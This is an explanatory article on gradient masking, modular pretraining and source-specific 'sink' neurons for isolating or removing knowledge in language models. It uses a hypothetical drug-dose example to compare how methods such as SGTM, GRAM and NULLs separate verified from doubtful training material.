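*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). SGTM reserves both MLP neurons and attention heads in every layer. It computes all gradients normally, then discards those for the protected weights. Cloud and colleagues' earlier method blocked the gradient signal partway through the calculation, which also distorts the gradients for earlier layers and leaves some protected matrices open to updates.

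SGTM divides the training data into three groups. In terms of the two tiers, it would work like this:

| Training document | Reserved parameters during prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forum | Active | Reserved only |
| Labelled as leaflet | Set to zero | Shared only |
| Unlabelled | Active | Both |

The treatment of labelled documents meets the exact condition, but unlabelled documents violate it even if none of them comes from the forum. When an unlabelled leaflet updates the shared weights, the reserved parameters are active and already contain forum claims. The update depends on what the reserved parameters contribute, so the forum indirectly affects the shared weights.

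In the first experiment, the researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to confine Spanish to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. The setup departed from the exact condition in two ways, even before they introduced labelling errors. They treated 75% of the English stories as unlabelled, and they let Spanish update the embeddings because many Spanish tokens never occur in English.

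The researchers then left a growing share of the Spanish stories unlabelled. Whenever some of the Spanish was unlabelled, switching off the reserved parameters left the model with less Spanish than filtering did. With 1% unlabelled, the model almost matched one that had never seen any Spanish. It learned English more slowly than the filtered model, ending at about the level the filtered model reached after 80% of its training.

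### The leakage ratio

To measure how much Spanish had reached the rest of the model, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. This gave them a curve from the number of Spanish tokens to the loss on Spanish. For a model trained with SGTM, they switched off the reserved parameters, measured its loss on Spanish and read off how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would have needed to do equally well. The leakage ratio is

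leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens / unlabelled Spanish tokens

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model had trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. Its loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000, so the ratio is

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

Filtering has a leakage ratio of 1 by definition, because the model trains normally on whatever the filter misses. With gradient masking, the ratio for the 64-million-parameter model stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. Smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, leaked more.

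A small ratio can still matter for a rare fact. If 10,000 unlabelled posts gave talvexine's limit as 60 mg and a ratio of 0.007 applied to individual claims, the shared weights would learn as much from those posts as from about 70 in ordinary training. That could be enough to change the model's answer if only one leaflet gave a different limit. But the measured ratio is an average over a whole language, and nobody has measured it for individual claims.

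### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The second experiment trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where an automatic classifier had assigned a topic to each article. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. The researchers compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science.

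A model's compute penalty is how much less computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. On biology, the penalty was 99% for SGTM and 95–96% for the filters. On neighbouring subjects, it was 38% for SGTM, 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one. On general knowledge, SGTM's penalty was about 5%, while the filtered models did better than the unfiltered one because they spent more of their training on general articles.

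The switched-off test is whether a model matches one trained without the material, so doing worse at biology than a filtered model isn't automatically a success. The filtered models were imperfect references here because the weak filter left in articles on medicine and other subjects, which also contain biology. The researchers think SGTM caught some of this hidden biology, but a generally weaker model would also have a higher loss.

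The relearning test helps separate these explanations. The researchers trained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until its loss on biology matched that of an unfiltered model. The SGTM model needed 350 steps, the same as the strictly filtered one, and the weakly filtered model needed 325. A model treated with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which tries to remove a subject from a finished model by corrupting its internal representations, needed only 50. When they repeated the test with filtered models that had stopped training early and were as weak as the SGTM model on general knowledge, the SGTM model took about as long as the weakly filtered one. The SGTM model's loss fell faster at first, so some of the biology was probably easy to recover.

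The result was much less encouraging with the reserved parameters switched on. The model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, meaning it had learned about as much biology as an ordinary model does with 15% of the training. A developer who reserved parameters for the forum in this way might find that those parameters held little of what patients had written. Shilov and colleagues reduced the penalty to 30% by reserving four times as many neurons and allowing more leakage, with biology also updating the embeddings and the second matrix of each MLP layer. With the reserved parameters off, the penalty fell to 88%.

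### Absorption

SGTM worked despite missing labels because the unlabelled Spanish stories mostly updated the parameters that already held Spanish. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Their explanation is that training on labelled data creates features in the reserved parameters that also help to predict similar unlabelled text. These features reduce the prediction error on that text, so it changes the shared weights less.

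An older design called DEMix provides some support for this explanation. It gives each kind of data its own MLP and runs only one at a time. In the forest experiment, the DEMix model treated unlabelled forest stories as ordinary ones, so its forest MLP was inactive on those stories and couldn't reduce the error. Absorption failed, and deleting the forest MLP removed no knowledge of forests unless every forest story had a label.

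Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly. They ran test stories without masking through a bilingual model trained with complete labels, and measured the size of the gradients relative to the size of the weights. Spanish stories produced much larger relative gradients in the reserved parameters than in the shared ones, but the gradients in the shared parameters were nearly as large for Spanish as for English. The researchers suggest that the direction of these gradients matters as well as their size, but leave the question open.

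Absorption can also spread further than the developer intended. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues confined learning about the token "California" to a single number in the residual stream of a 303-million-parameter model. Afterwards, the tokens most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed. This spread is helpful for removing a subject, but for talvexine it could mean that parameters reserved for the forum's claims also store related facts from the leaflets.

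### Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules

The largest experiments so far are in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026). Their method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), adds a small group of neurons to every MLP layer for each restricted subject. The embeddings, the attention layers and the original MLP neurons form the shared core. The core and each module have separate AdamW optimisers.

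Two probabilities control the updates. When the model trains on virology, the core and the virology module are both active. The module always changes, and the core changes with probability p_as. When the model trains on general text, the core always changes, and with probability p_cr a randomly chosen module is also active and changes. Setting both probabilities to 0 gives the exact condition, apart from details such as the learning-rate schedule. The researchers found that moderate values worked best, with p_as between 0.3 and 0.5 and p_cr between 0.2 and 0.5.

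They measure performance with the compute ratio:

CR = (training steps after which the baseline reaches the model's loss) / (all the baseline's training steps)

The baseline is an ordinary model trained on all the data. A GRAM model that predicts virology as well as the baseline did halfway through training has a compute ratio of 0.5 on virology.

In a first experiment, they trained models with 26 million parameters on children's stories and reserved modules for four of the 48 topics. Roland and colleagues then compared GRAM with every module off against a model trained without those topics:

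| Removed topic | Model trained without it | GRAM with all modules off |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | 0.637 | 0.612 |
| Alien encounters | 0.689 | 0.691 |
| Bygone eras | 0.899 | 0.903 |
| Cultural traditions | 0.844 | 0.851 |

This is close to a switched-off test, and GRAM nearly passes it. The ratios also depend on how much a topic overlaps with the rest of the data. A model that had never trained on stories about bygone eras still predicted them almost as well as the baseline, because it had learned most of what it needed from other stories. The forum and the leaflets share a subject, so their ratios would probably be closer still.

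### What the two probabilities trade off

The researchers varied each probability in the same setting. Raising p_as from 0 to 1 improved performance on general stories from 0.90 to 0.97 and on topics whose modules were active from 0.88 to 1.04, but it also raised performance on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. Both the improvement and the leakage occur because the core learns from the restricted stories. The gains on general stories and active topics therefore measure how much performance is lost under strict separation, at least for children's stories.

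Varying p_cr measures the gap in the exact condition. At p_cr = 0, the modules had never trained on general stories, and turning one on lowered the model's score on those stories from 0.98 to 0.87. At moderate values, the score was about 0.93 both with a module on and with all modules off, so the first had improved and the second had worsened. At p_cr = 1, the core had come to depend on the modules, and its score without them fell to 0.79.

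### Larger models and real subjects

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and code plus about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The next table gives compute ratios averaged over five configurations, one with no restricted subject and four with one restricted subject each. The "Retrained" figures are from after further training on about half a million tokens of each removed subject. MaxEnt is another method that tries to remove knowledge from a finished model.

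| Method | General text | Active subjects | Removed subjects | Removed subjects, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (five models) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

GRAM's figures are surprisingly good given how much restricted text reached its core. Roland and colleagues set p_as to 0.5 and sampled the virology text three times as often as usual, so each virology document updated the core about 1.5 times on average. Absorption may explain why this did so little damage. Once the virology module predicts a token well, the error is small, so the core receives only a small gradient.

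Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and kept only general text and virology. With the other modules off, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects fell from 0.70 in the smallest model to 0.42 in the largest, while the filtered models' ratio fell from 0.67 to 0.42. Retraining on half a million tokens raised GRAM's ratio to 1.09 in the smallest model, completely undoing the removal, but only to 0.45 in the largest. They point out that these ratios are relative to a baseline of the same size, and that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The results for the two largest sizes come from one run each.

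At 5 billion parameters, the compute ratio on virology with its module active jumped to 1.51, which was plainly wrong. Roland and colleagues traced the error to how they summed gradients. To save memory, developers often process a large batch in several pieces and sum the gradients before updating the weights. In the smaller runs, the same sum included gradients from both general text and virology, which diluted the virology module's updates. The researchers had compensated by showing the model more virology. At 5 billion parameters, they fixed the sums but kept the extra virology. In a test at 200 million parameters, the fix alone raised the ratio on active subjects from 0.75 to 1.11. A developer who wanted exact separation would have to check for this mixing, because it can apply one tier's gradients to the other tier's parameters without any visible error.

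### Where GRAM and LoRA differ

In the main experiment, GRAM did no better than adding LoRA adapters to a model trained only on general text. With the adapters off, that model has no leakage from labelled data, because its weights were never trained on the restricted subjects. The two methods differed in two other experiments.

When the researchers switched on all four GRAM modules together, the compute ratio on virology was 0.95, compared with 0.99 when only the virology module was active. On general text, the ratio fell from 0.96 to 0.90. The drops were much larger with all four LoRA adapters active, from 0.95 to 0.78 on virology and from 0.95 to 0.76 on general text. General text corresponds to the high-confidence tier, so even GRAM's modules would reduce performance on that tier in the switched-on test.

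The shape of the added weights doesn't seem to explain the differences between the methods. At 100 million parameters, the researchers gave GRAM LoRA-style modules and the adapter method small MLPs, and the results still followed the training method. They didn't test several modules at once in this comparison. GRAM's core had at least been trained with one random module active, which may be why it still worked with four. Roland and colleagues say they don't yet have a clear explanation.

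The other experiment removed the labels from half of the data. Filtering and LoRA treated unlabelled documents as general text, while GRAM trained on them with every module active and updated all the weights. With the modules off, GRAM's compute ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both alternatives. After retraining, it was 0.76, compared with 0.85 and 0.86. The researchers removed the labels at random and list content-dependent errors as a question for future work. A classifier for unreliable claims would probably make such errors, because plausible falsehoods are the hardest to spot.

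All three groups describe their results as early. Cloud and colleagues found that routing was sensitive to the choice of data and neurons. Shilov and colleagues had to rely on average loss because their models, far smaller than commercial ones, were too weak for tests of dangerous knowledge. Roland and colleagues also rely on loss, and they don't know whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would break down the separation. They also warn that some subjects may overlap too much for any method to separate them cleanly. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to its production models.

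### When the label is confidence

The leaflet and the forum are an extreme case of overlap because they discuss the same drug in the same words. The exact condition still works because it relies only on labels. A developer usually knows which website a document came from, so labels for the two tiers may be easier to get than labels for virology. But labels based on source would miss some claims. If a news article in the high-confidence tier repeats the forum's 60 mg figure, that figure trains the shared weights just as a verified fact would.

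Absorption is much less likely to help with such mistakes. Suppose an unlabelled document updates both sets of neurons in an MLP layer. The update to each neuron's output vector is proportional to that neuron's activity aᵢ, so the share of the total update (in squared size) that goes to the reserved neurons is

r = Σ_{i reserved} aᵢ² / Σ_{all i} aᵢ²

Neurons reserved for Spanish are strongly active in a Spanish story, so r, the share of the update that reserved neurons take, is large. But after the words "The maximum daily dose of talvexine is", r is the same whether the next word is "40" or "60", because the neurons' activities depend only on the words so far. If r is 0.8, the neurons reserved for low-confidence material take 80% of the update from both an unlabelled forum post and an unlabelled leaflet. Switching them off would remove most of what the model had learned from the leaflet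 and leave a fifth of the forum post's update in place.

Real forum posts differ from leaflets in style, and the model could use spelling, slang or a website's name earlier in the text to activate different neurons. Absorption would then sort documents by style. A carefully written post with the wrong dose would update the shared weights, and information from a plainly worded leaflet might be stored partly in the forum's neurons.

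The other relaxations could also have different effects. If p_as is above 0, some forum posts push the shared weights towards 60 mg. The leaflets push them back towards 40 mg, which might limit the damage for a drug with many leaflets but would do little for a rare drug with few. If p_cr is above 0, the reserved parameters also train on leaflets. This is meant to make them harmless when active, but where a leaflet and a forum post use the same wording, they would have to predict both doses, so they need some cue in the text to determine which dose to predict.

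Masking single tokens might reduce what the model loses under strict separation. Cloud and colleagues chose which tokens to route one at a time. A developer could likewise mask only the dose in each forum post, so that the rest of the post would still train the shared weights on how patients describe side effects. But a post may continue with "so I take three 20 mg tablets", and the model could learn the higher limit from that sentence.

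Average loss would be a poor way to check any of this. If a model's probability for the correct dose falls from 90% to 10%, its loss on that token rises by ln 9 ≈ 2.2, but the average over a 200-token leaflet rises by only 0.011. A compute ratio could therefore stay close to 1 while the model gives the wrong dose.

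## Neurons assigned to individual sources

Strict gradient masking keeps the forum's claims out of the shared weights, but it also keeps out everything else the model could learn from the forum, such as how patients describe side effects. Another approach lets every document update the shared weights and adds MLP neurons that are active only for certain documents. General patterns should then end up in the shared weights, and details specific to one document should end up in its own neurons, without the developer having to sort them.

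Assigning neurons to individual sources works well for removing a single source. It is less suited to separating high-confidence from low-confidence material, because it sorts information by how many sources contain it, and many doubtful sources can repeat the same false claim.

### Why memorised text is hard to remove

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first tested whether they could remove memorised text from an ordinary model. They trained a model with 344 million parameters on 20,000 children's stories that appeared once and 100 others that appeared 128 times. In a second version, they attached strings of random tokens to the 100 repeated stories. They then used two existing methods to find the neurons responsible for the repeated text and switched those neurons off.

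One of the methods removed the random strings effectively but worked less well on ordinary stories. With both methods, removing ordinary stories also did more damage to the model's predictions on new stories. The model had apparently memorised natural text with the same neurons it used for language in general. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) likewise suggests that memorisation is hard to pinpoint and probably spread widely through a model.

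Ghosal and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why training tends to mix memorised text into directions the network already uses. In a simplified network with two linear layers, gradient descent ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Storing a change of size 1 in one new direction adds 1 to that sum. Spreading it evenly over ten directions already in use adds only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, plus an amount that is small if the existing weights are small. Real transformers aren't linear, so the proof is only a plausible explanation for them.

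The researchers also tried gradient masking, so that repeated stories updated one group of MLP neurons and all other stories updated the rest. Both groups stayed active on every story, which breaks the condition for exact separation. The model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model. Late in training, removing the neurons reserved for repeated stories made these predictions even worse, because the other neurons had adapted to their presence.

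### Why details settle in rarely active neurons

Their alternative keeps 70% of the MLP neurons active on every story and puts the rest in a pool of "memorization sinks". Each story's identifier determines which 30% of the pool is active, so the same neurons are active every time the story appears. All active neurons learn from the story in the ordinary way. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) used a similar idea earlier. It tied neurons to individual training images and confined the memorisation of wrongly labelled images to those neurons.

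A story's details collect in the pool because of interference. Each repetition pushes the weights towards the story, and training on other documents pushes them away again. Shared neurons receive all of these opposing updates, while a pool neuron receives only those from documents that activate it. In simplified form, the net push towards a memorised token is

push ≈ η [ k(1 − c) − p(N − k)εc ]

where η is the step size, k is how often the story appears in N training steps, ε is the similarity between its neuron activity and that of other documents, and c is the probability that the model gives the token on those documents. The share of other documents on which the neurons are active is p, which equals 1 for shared neurons. (The researchers prove an upper limit for shared neurons and a lower limit for the pool, with slightly different constants.)

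Suppose k = 100, N = 100,000, ε = 0.1 and c = 0.01. The push in the shared neurons, in units of η, is 99 − 99.9 = −0.9, so other documents erase everything these neurons learned from the story. In pool neurons with p = 0.3, the push is 99 − 30 = 69.

What the shared neurons have already memorised of the story can also fade. Once the pool neurons predict the story well, its loss is small, so training does little more to fit the shared neurons to it. In the experiment, the loss on repeated stories with the pool switched off did start to rise again late in training.

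With the pool off, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. Its loss on the repeated stories rose to roughly 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them, so the shared neurons still held part of the memorised text. In larger models (360 million and 1.7 billion parameters) trained mostly on web text, switching off the pool closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories.

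Isolation broke down when each story activated 70% of the pool. It also depended on consistent identifiers. Randomly changing the identifier on 10% of repetitions did little harm, but at 50% isolation was much worse.

### Independent evidence on interference

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf et al., 2026) studied memorised passages in six Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. For passages occurring more than five times in the training data, updates from other data worked against the memory for most of training, especially in the lower layers. This supports the interference account.

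However, updates from other data had almost no average effect on passages that the models had memorised after five or fewer occurrences, probably because the models stored them in directions that other data seldom uses. Rarely active neurons would offer less of an advantage for such passages, and a claim from a single forum post might stay in the shared weights. Forgetting was also weaker in larger models. Eichin and colleagues had to simulate the updates from saved checkpoints, and they studied only 32 passages in each group. They tested only word-for-word recall, so their results may not apply to facts that a model can state in its own words.

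### How NULLs assigns neurons to sources

Memorization sinks separate memorised text from general ability, but they weren't designed to remove one chosen source. In 2026, Ghosal and colleagues adapted them for that purpose in Natively Unlearnable LLMs (NULLs). A source can be a single document, a publisher or a group of documents on one topic. The method has four steps:

1. The developer divides the MLP neurons in every layer into a shared backbone, which is always active, and a pool of sink neurons.
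2. The source's identifier, such as an article's title, seeds a pseudo-random number generator that picks the source's sink neurons. The same identifier always gives the same selection, or mask. Articles on similar subjects get unrelated masks.
3. During training, each document runs through the backbone and its source's sink neurons, with the rest of the pool set to zero. Ordinary gradient descent updates everything that is active.
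4. After training, the operator decides which mask to apply to each question.

If B is the backbone and M(s) is the set of sink neurons for source s, an MLP layer computes

FF(x, s) = Σ_{i∈B} aᵢ(x) vᵢ + Σ_{i∈M(s)} aᵢ(x) vᵢ

where aᵢ(x) is the activity of neuron i and vᵢ is its output vector. The attention layers, embeddings and output layer remain shared. The researchers also stopped attention from passing information between different articles in the same stretch of training text.

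The model was tested in two modes. Sink-on applies the mask of the source the question is about. Sink-off applies the mask of the other source whose text has the most similar internal representation in the model. The sink-off model therefore still uses part of the pool.

### How much the sources overlap

For Wikipedia, each layer had 500 backbone neurons and a pool of 8,000, with 100 sink neurons for each of about 6 million articles. On average, two articles share

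100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 sink neurons

and each sink neuron serves

6,000,000 × 100 / 8,000 = 75,000 articles.

A strict partition of the pool would have room for only 80 articles. With random masks, about 72% of article pairs share at least one sink neuron in a given layer, and no neuron belongs to one article alone. The separation is therefore statistical, with each article's details spread over one of about 10²³² possible combinations of 100 neurons. Any other article activates 1.25% of that combination on average. With p = 0.0125 in the earlier example, the push towards a memorised detail is about 98, close to the 99 it would be without interference.

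The overlap matters when a developer wants to erase a source permanently. Ghosal and colleagues point out that the developer could zero the weights of the source's sink neurons, but every other article would lose 1.25 of its 100 neurons on average. After 80 erasures, an article would have about 37 neurons left (100 × (1 − 0.0125)⁸⁰). In their experiments, they avoided this damage by changing the mask instead of the weights. However, the source's content then stays in the weights, and anyone who has them and knows the source's identifier can switch it back on.

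### Measuring what the model knows

The researchers used GPT-5 to turn factual sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions with plausible wrong answers. They scored each question by the truth ratio:

TR = P(â | q)^(1/|â|) / [ (1/n) Σⱼ P(ãⱼ | q)^(1/|ãⱼ|) ]

Here q is the question, â is a paraphrase of the correct answer, and ã₁ to ãₙ are wrong answers. The exponents adjust for answer length, since a longer answer would otherwise get a lower probability for having more tokens.

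The measure comes from *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark for unlearning, where the scale is reversed. According to *Replay What Matters* (2026), the TOFU version divides the geometric mean of the wrong answers' probabilities by the probability of the correct one, so a low value means that the model gives the correct answer a high probability relative to the wrong ones.

A model counts as knowing a fact if its truth ratio is above 1, but it may still give the wrong answer. Suppose it gives the correct dose, 40 mg, a probability of 30%, and gives 60, 20 and 80 mg probabilities of 50%, 6% and 4%. The wrong answers average 20%, so the truth ratio is 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5, but the model's most likely answer is 60 mg. When the tiers contradict each other, a developer should directly compare the probabilities of the leaflet's dose and the forum's.

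### Removing one Wikipedia article

The Wikipedia model had 1 billion parameters and went through the corpus seven times. Ghosal and colleagues divided its facts into three groups:

| Group | Where the fact appears | Truth ratio of a model retrained without the article |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | One article | Below 1 |
| Inferred | One article | Above 1 |
| Shared | Several articles | Not used to define the group |

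They first compared the two modes on 200 facts that appeared in one article and 200 that appeared in several. With sink-off, the truth ratios of shared facts barely changed, while most of those for article-specific facts fell close to zero. Comparison with the retrained model suggested that the article-specific facts whose ratios stayed high were largely ones a model could work out without the article. Sink-off preserved these inferred facts and removed the unique ones. The retrained model scores below 1 on unique facts by definition, so only the sink-off model's low scores on them are informative.

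The researchers tried two conventional unlearning methods. Gradient ascent trains a finished model to predict the target article badly, and negative preference optimization (NPO) is a later method meant to avoid the collapse that gradient ascent can cause. Both damaged facts from related articles about as quickly as they removed facts from the target article.

The result is encouraging for a developer who wants to remove one fabricated forum post, as long as no other post repeats its claims.

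### Removing the Harry Potter books

The second experiment treated a much larger body of text, the seven Harry Potter books, as one source. The researchers sorted a corpus of web pages into 5,000 clusters by meaning, treated each cluster as a source too, and trained another model with 1 billion parameters on the pages and the books. For comparison, they trained a model of the same size on the web pages alone.

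The sink-off NULLs model matched the reference in loss on the books and in truth ratio on 200 questions about them. It was also about as resistant as the reference to an automated search for prompts that would make it reproduce passages from the books, as it had been in the relearning test. Given the opening words of the first book, the sink-on model wrote about Hogwarts and Dudley, while the sink-off model wrote about a city council meeting.

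The names and events of the series recur throughout the seven books, so repetitive text under a single identifier can still end up mostly in that identifier's sink. This is relevant to a forum where many people repeat the same claim. But the books were one source among 5,001, and the experiment didn't test their contents against a verified source that contradicted them.

### Pool size and general ability

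On a quarter of Wikipedia, the researchers reduced the pool of sink neurons but kept the number per article fixed. The masks then overlapped more, and the model learned less from each article. The gap between sink-off and retraining also widened slightly, which indicates some leakage into the backbone. In another test, they kept the overlap ratio fixed and raised the number of sink neurons per article from 50 to 250. The average truth ratio with sink-on rose from about 1 to about 5.8, while sink-off showed no consistent change. The number of sink neurons per source therefore seems to control mainly how much the model learns from it.

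NULLs recalled article-specific facts about as well as an ordinary transformer of the same size. It averaged 56.0% across four general benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for the ordinary model. Both models are too weak for the comparison to cover harder skills. On Winogrande, where guessing would give 50%, they scored 53% and 51%. The researchers did not test models much larger than 1 billion parameters, or test whether the separation would survive later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions.

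It is also uncertain whether forum content can leak through shared attention, because NULLs masks only MLP neurons. In Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters, Eichin and colleagues could stop word-for-word recall by intervening on a single attention head. The sink-off results suggest that little leaked through shared attention in these experiments, but such leakage remains possible.

### When many sources repeat a false claim

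NULLs is meant to keep a fact when several sources contain it. This makes sense for Wikipedia, where removing one article about a city shouldn't make the model forget which country the city is in. But the method can't distinguish repeated claims that are true from those that are false.

Suppose that every document is its own source, that one leaflet gives talvexine's limit as 40 mg and that 900 forum posts give 60 mg. If all active neurons respond equally strongly, every backbone neuron receives 900 updates towards 60. A sink neuron belonging to a particular post receives one from that post and about 899 / 80 ≈ 11 from others that happen to use it. With updates of equal size, the contributions to the answer "60" are

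backbone: 500 × 900 = 450,000

one post's sink: 100 × 12 = 1,200

so more than 99% of the claim is in the backbone. The leaflet's dose, on the other hand, appears in only one source, so the model would tend to store it in the leaflet's sink. With every sink switched off, the model would probably answer 60 mg. This is the reverse of what the developer wants, because the doubtful claim is in the shared weights and the verified fact is in neurons that the operator can disable.

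The real proportions would differ, since updates shrink as the model learns. But the theory behind memorization sinks supports the same conclusion. Ghosal and colleagues assume in their proof that no other document ends with the memorised token, so every other document interferes with the memory. If hundreds of other posts also end with "60", they reinforce the memory instead. The experiment with inconsistent identifiers also gives some support, because a claim in 900 separate posts resembles a story whose identifier changes each time it appears.

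NULLs would still pass its own test if the developer removed a single post, since a model retrained on the other 899 would also answer 60 mg. But the model would fail the switched-off test if the developer removed the whole forum, because the backbone would still contain the claim, while the retrained reference would have been trained without it. Ghosal and colleagues describe removal requests that don't match a source defined before training as an open problem. Their sink-off mode could make these requests harder to handle, because the source closest to a forum post is likely to be another post from the same forum.

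If every poster gave a different wrong dose, each dose would be unique to one source and more likely to end up in that source's sink. But errors don't have to be identical to reach the backbone. In one of Krestnikov's experiments with contradictory mathematical solutions, a model with 474 million parameters assigned 54.9% of the probability to the correct answer when the errors were random. It assigned 43.4% when a digit in the problem determined which error appeared. Part of that fall may reflect lower confidence in the correct answer, which was still more probable than the particular error in the training data. Even so, a learnable pattern of errors evidently had more influence than random ones. If posters routinely recommended one and a half times the official limit, the backbone could learn that rule and apply it to drugs never mentioned on the forum.

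### One sink for the whole low-confidence tier

A developer could instead give every forum post the same identifier, so that they all share one sink. The following analysis is untested and assumes that training on leaflets uses only the backbone, while training on forum posts uses the backbone and the forum's sink.

This should help with talvexine's dose. The model can predict both kinds of document only if the backbone alone favors 40 and the forum's sink outweighs it. For example, the backbone might give "40" a lead of 3 points and the sink might add 6 points to "60", which then leads by 3 on forum posts. Switching off the sink gives 40 mg. But the model may take a long time to get there. With 500 backbone neurons and 100 sink neurons, the backbone takes about five-sixths of each early update from the forum, so it learns 60 mg first, and training on the leaflet has to reverse this. With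 one leaflet and 900 posts, training might end before that happens.

A claim is harder to remove from the backbone if no leaflet addresses it. If the posts also claim that talvexine is safe with alcohol and no verified document mentions alcohol, only interference from unrelated text can remove that claim. In the earlier example, interference cancelled the effect of 100 repetitions. With 900 repetitions, the push in the backbone is 891 − 99 = 792, so most of the claim would survive there. The second effect, in which the sink learns the claim and the backbone stops receiving updates, would limit how much the backbone learns but wouldn't necessarily remove what it had already learned.

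A larger sink would help. With 2,000 sink neurons, the sink would take 80% of each update and the backbone 20%. If the claim's score had to rise by 5 points, about 1 point would end up in the backbone, which might still be enough to change an otherwise uncertain answer.

The sink's protection also depends on the size of the tier. Its neurons are active on every forum post, so p is the forum's share of all training documents. The sink avoids 95% of the interference that reaches the backbone when p is 5%, but only 10% when p is 90%, and memorization sinks had already stopped working well at 70%. A single sink is therefore better suited to doubtful material that makes up a small part of the corpus than to material that makes up most of it.

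The developer would also lose the ability to remove individual posts. Each post could activate its own small sink alongside the forum's, but the forum's larger sink would probably learn much of the same content. Either way, the model would still tend to answer 60 mg whenever the forum's sink was active.

The Wikipedia experiment could test this with modest changes. Researchers could invent several hundred drugs, put a false dose for each into 1, 10 or 100 articles, and give only half of the drugs a verified leaflet. One model would have a sink for every article, and another would have a single sink for all the false articles. Researchers would then turn off the relevant sinks and compare each model to one retrained without the false articles. This would show how many times a claim must be repeated before it reaches the backbone.

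## Separate modules and stores outside the weights

With sink neurons, every forum post still updates the shared weights, so a claim that many posts repeat can end up stored there. Developers can prevent this by training the shared weights on the leaflets alone, freezing them, and then training a separate module on the forum posts. They can also keep individual facts out of the weights and have the model look them up in a database.

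### Adapters on a frozen base

The usual added module is a LoRA adapter (the name stands for low-rank adaptation). It leaves a weight matrix W₀ as it is and learns a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is much smaller than d and k. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has nearly 17 million parameters, while a rank-1 adapter for it has only 8,192.

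For an input x, the layer computes W₀x + B(Ax). Deleting the adapter leaves W₀x, the layer's original output for every input. Since training changed only A and B, this returns the whole model exactly to its earlier state.

This works only if the developer keeps the adapter separate. Many developers merge it by adding BA to W₀, which saves computation. If they then discard the original matrix, subtracting BA may not recover it, because computers round sums. On a machine that kept three significant digits, adding 1.00 to a weight of 0.00123 would give 1.00, and subtracting 1.00 would then give 0.

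Restoring the base is also not enough to pass the switched-off test if the base was already trained on posts from the forum. If a developer downloads a general model, the web text it was trained on may include those posts.

### What an adapter does to known facts

While the adapter is active, it can change any answer. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, measured the size of this effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wrote 21,036 questions from DBpedia, a public database of facts, and sorted them with a simplified version of Gekhman and colleagues' categories. There were 2,732 HighlyKnown questions, 3,931 MaybeKnown and 14,373 Unknown, meaning the model never answered them correctly.

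They then trained rank-1 adapters on between 1 and 3,000 of the Unknown facts. In some runs, they added one or ten HighlyKnown facts for each Unknown fact, or one or ten paraphrases of its question. Without these additions, the adapters learned at least 98% of the Unknown facts, even when there were 3,000.

To measure the side effects, the researchers tested every question again. The positive shift counts facts that moved to a better category, and the negative shift counts those that moved to a worse one:

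| New facts | Positive shift, new facts only | Negative shift, new facts only | Negative shift, 1 known fact added per new fact | Negative shift, 10 known facts added per new fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.053 | 0.054 | 0.118 |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.245 | 0.181 | 0.158 |
| 100 | 0.067 | 0.172 | 0.151 | 0.181 |
| 500 | 0.096 | 0.195 | 0.191 | 0.213 |
| 3,000 | 0.222 | 0.235 | 0.202 | 0.149 |

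Without additions, the model always lost more than it gained. Learning ten new facts did more damage than learning 500, apparently because the model kept giving the same few answers. After learning ten facts, it answered with the French town of Alençon in 9,393 cases, an extreme form of priming.

Pletenev and colleagues recommend mixing known facts into the training data. Adding one known fact per new fact usually reduced the negative shift. Adding ten reduced it most when there were 3,000 new facts, but in that run the adapter learned only 48% of the new facts, so it may have done less damage because it learned less. The mixture looks worse if one counts only the facts that the model went from always answering correctly to never answering correctly. With 100 new facts, the model lost 314 such facts without additions, 425 with one known fact per new fact, and 618 with ten.

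Paraphrases helped the adapter learn faster and did less harm on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. But adding ten examples of either kind per new fact significantly lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

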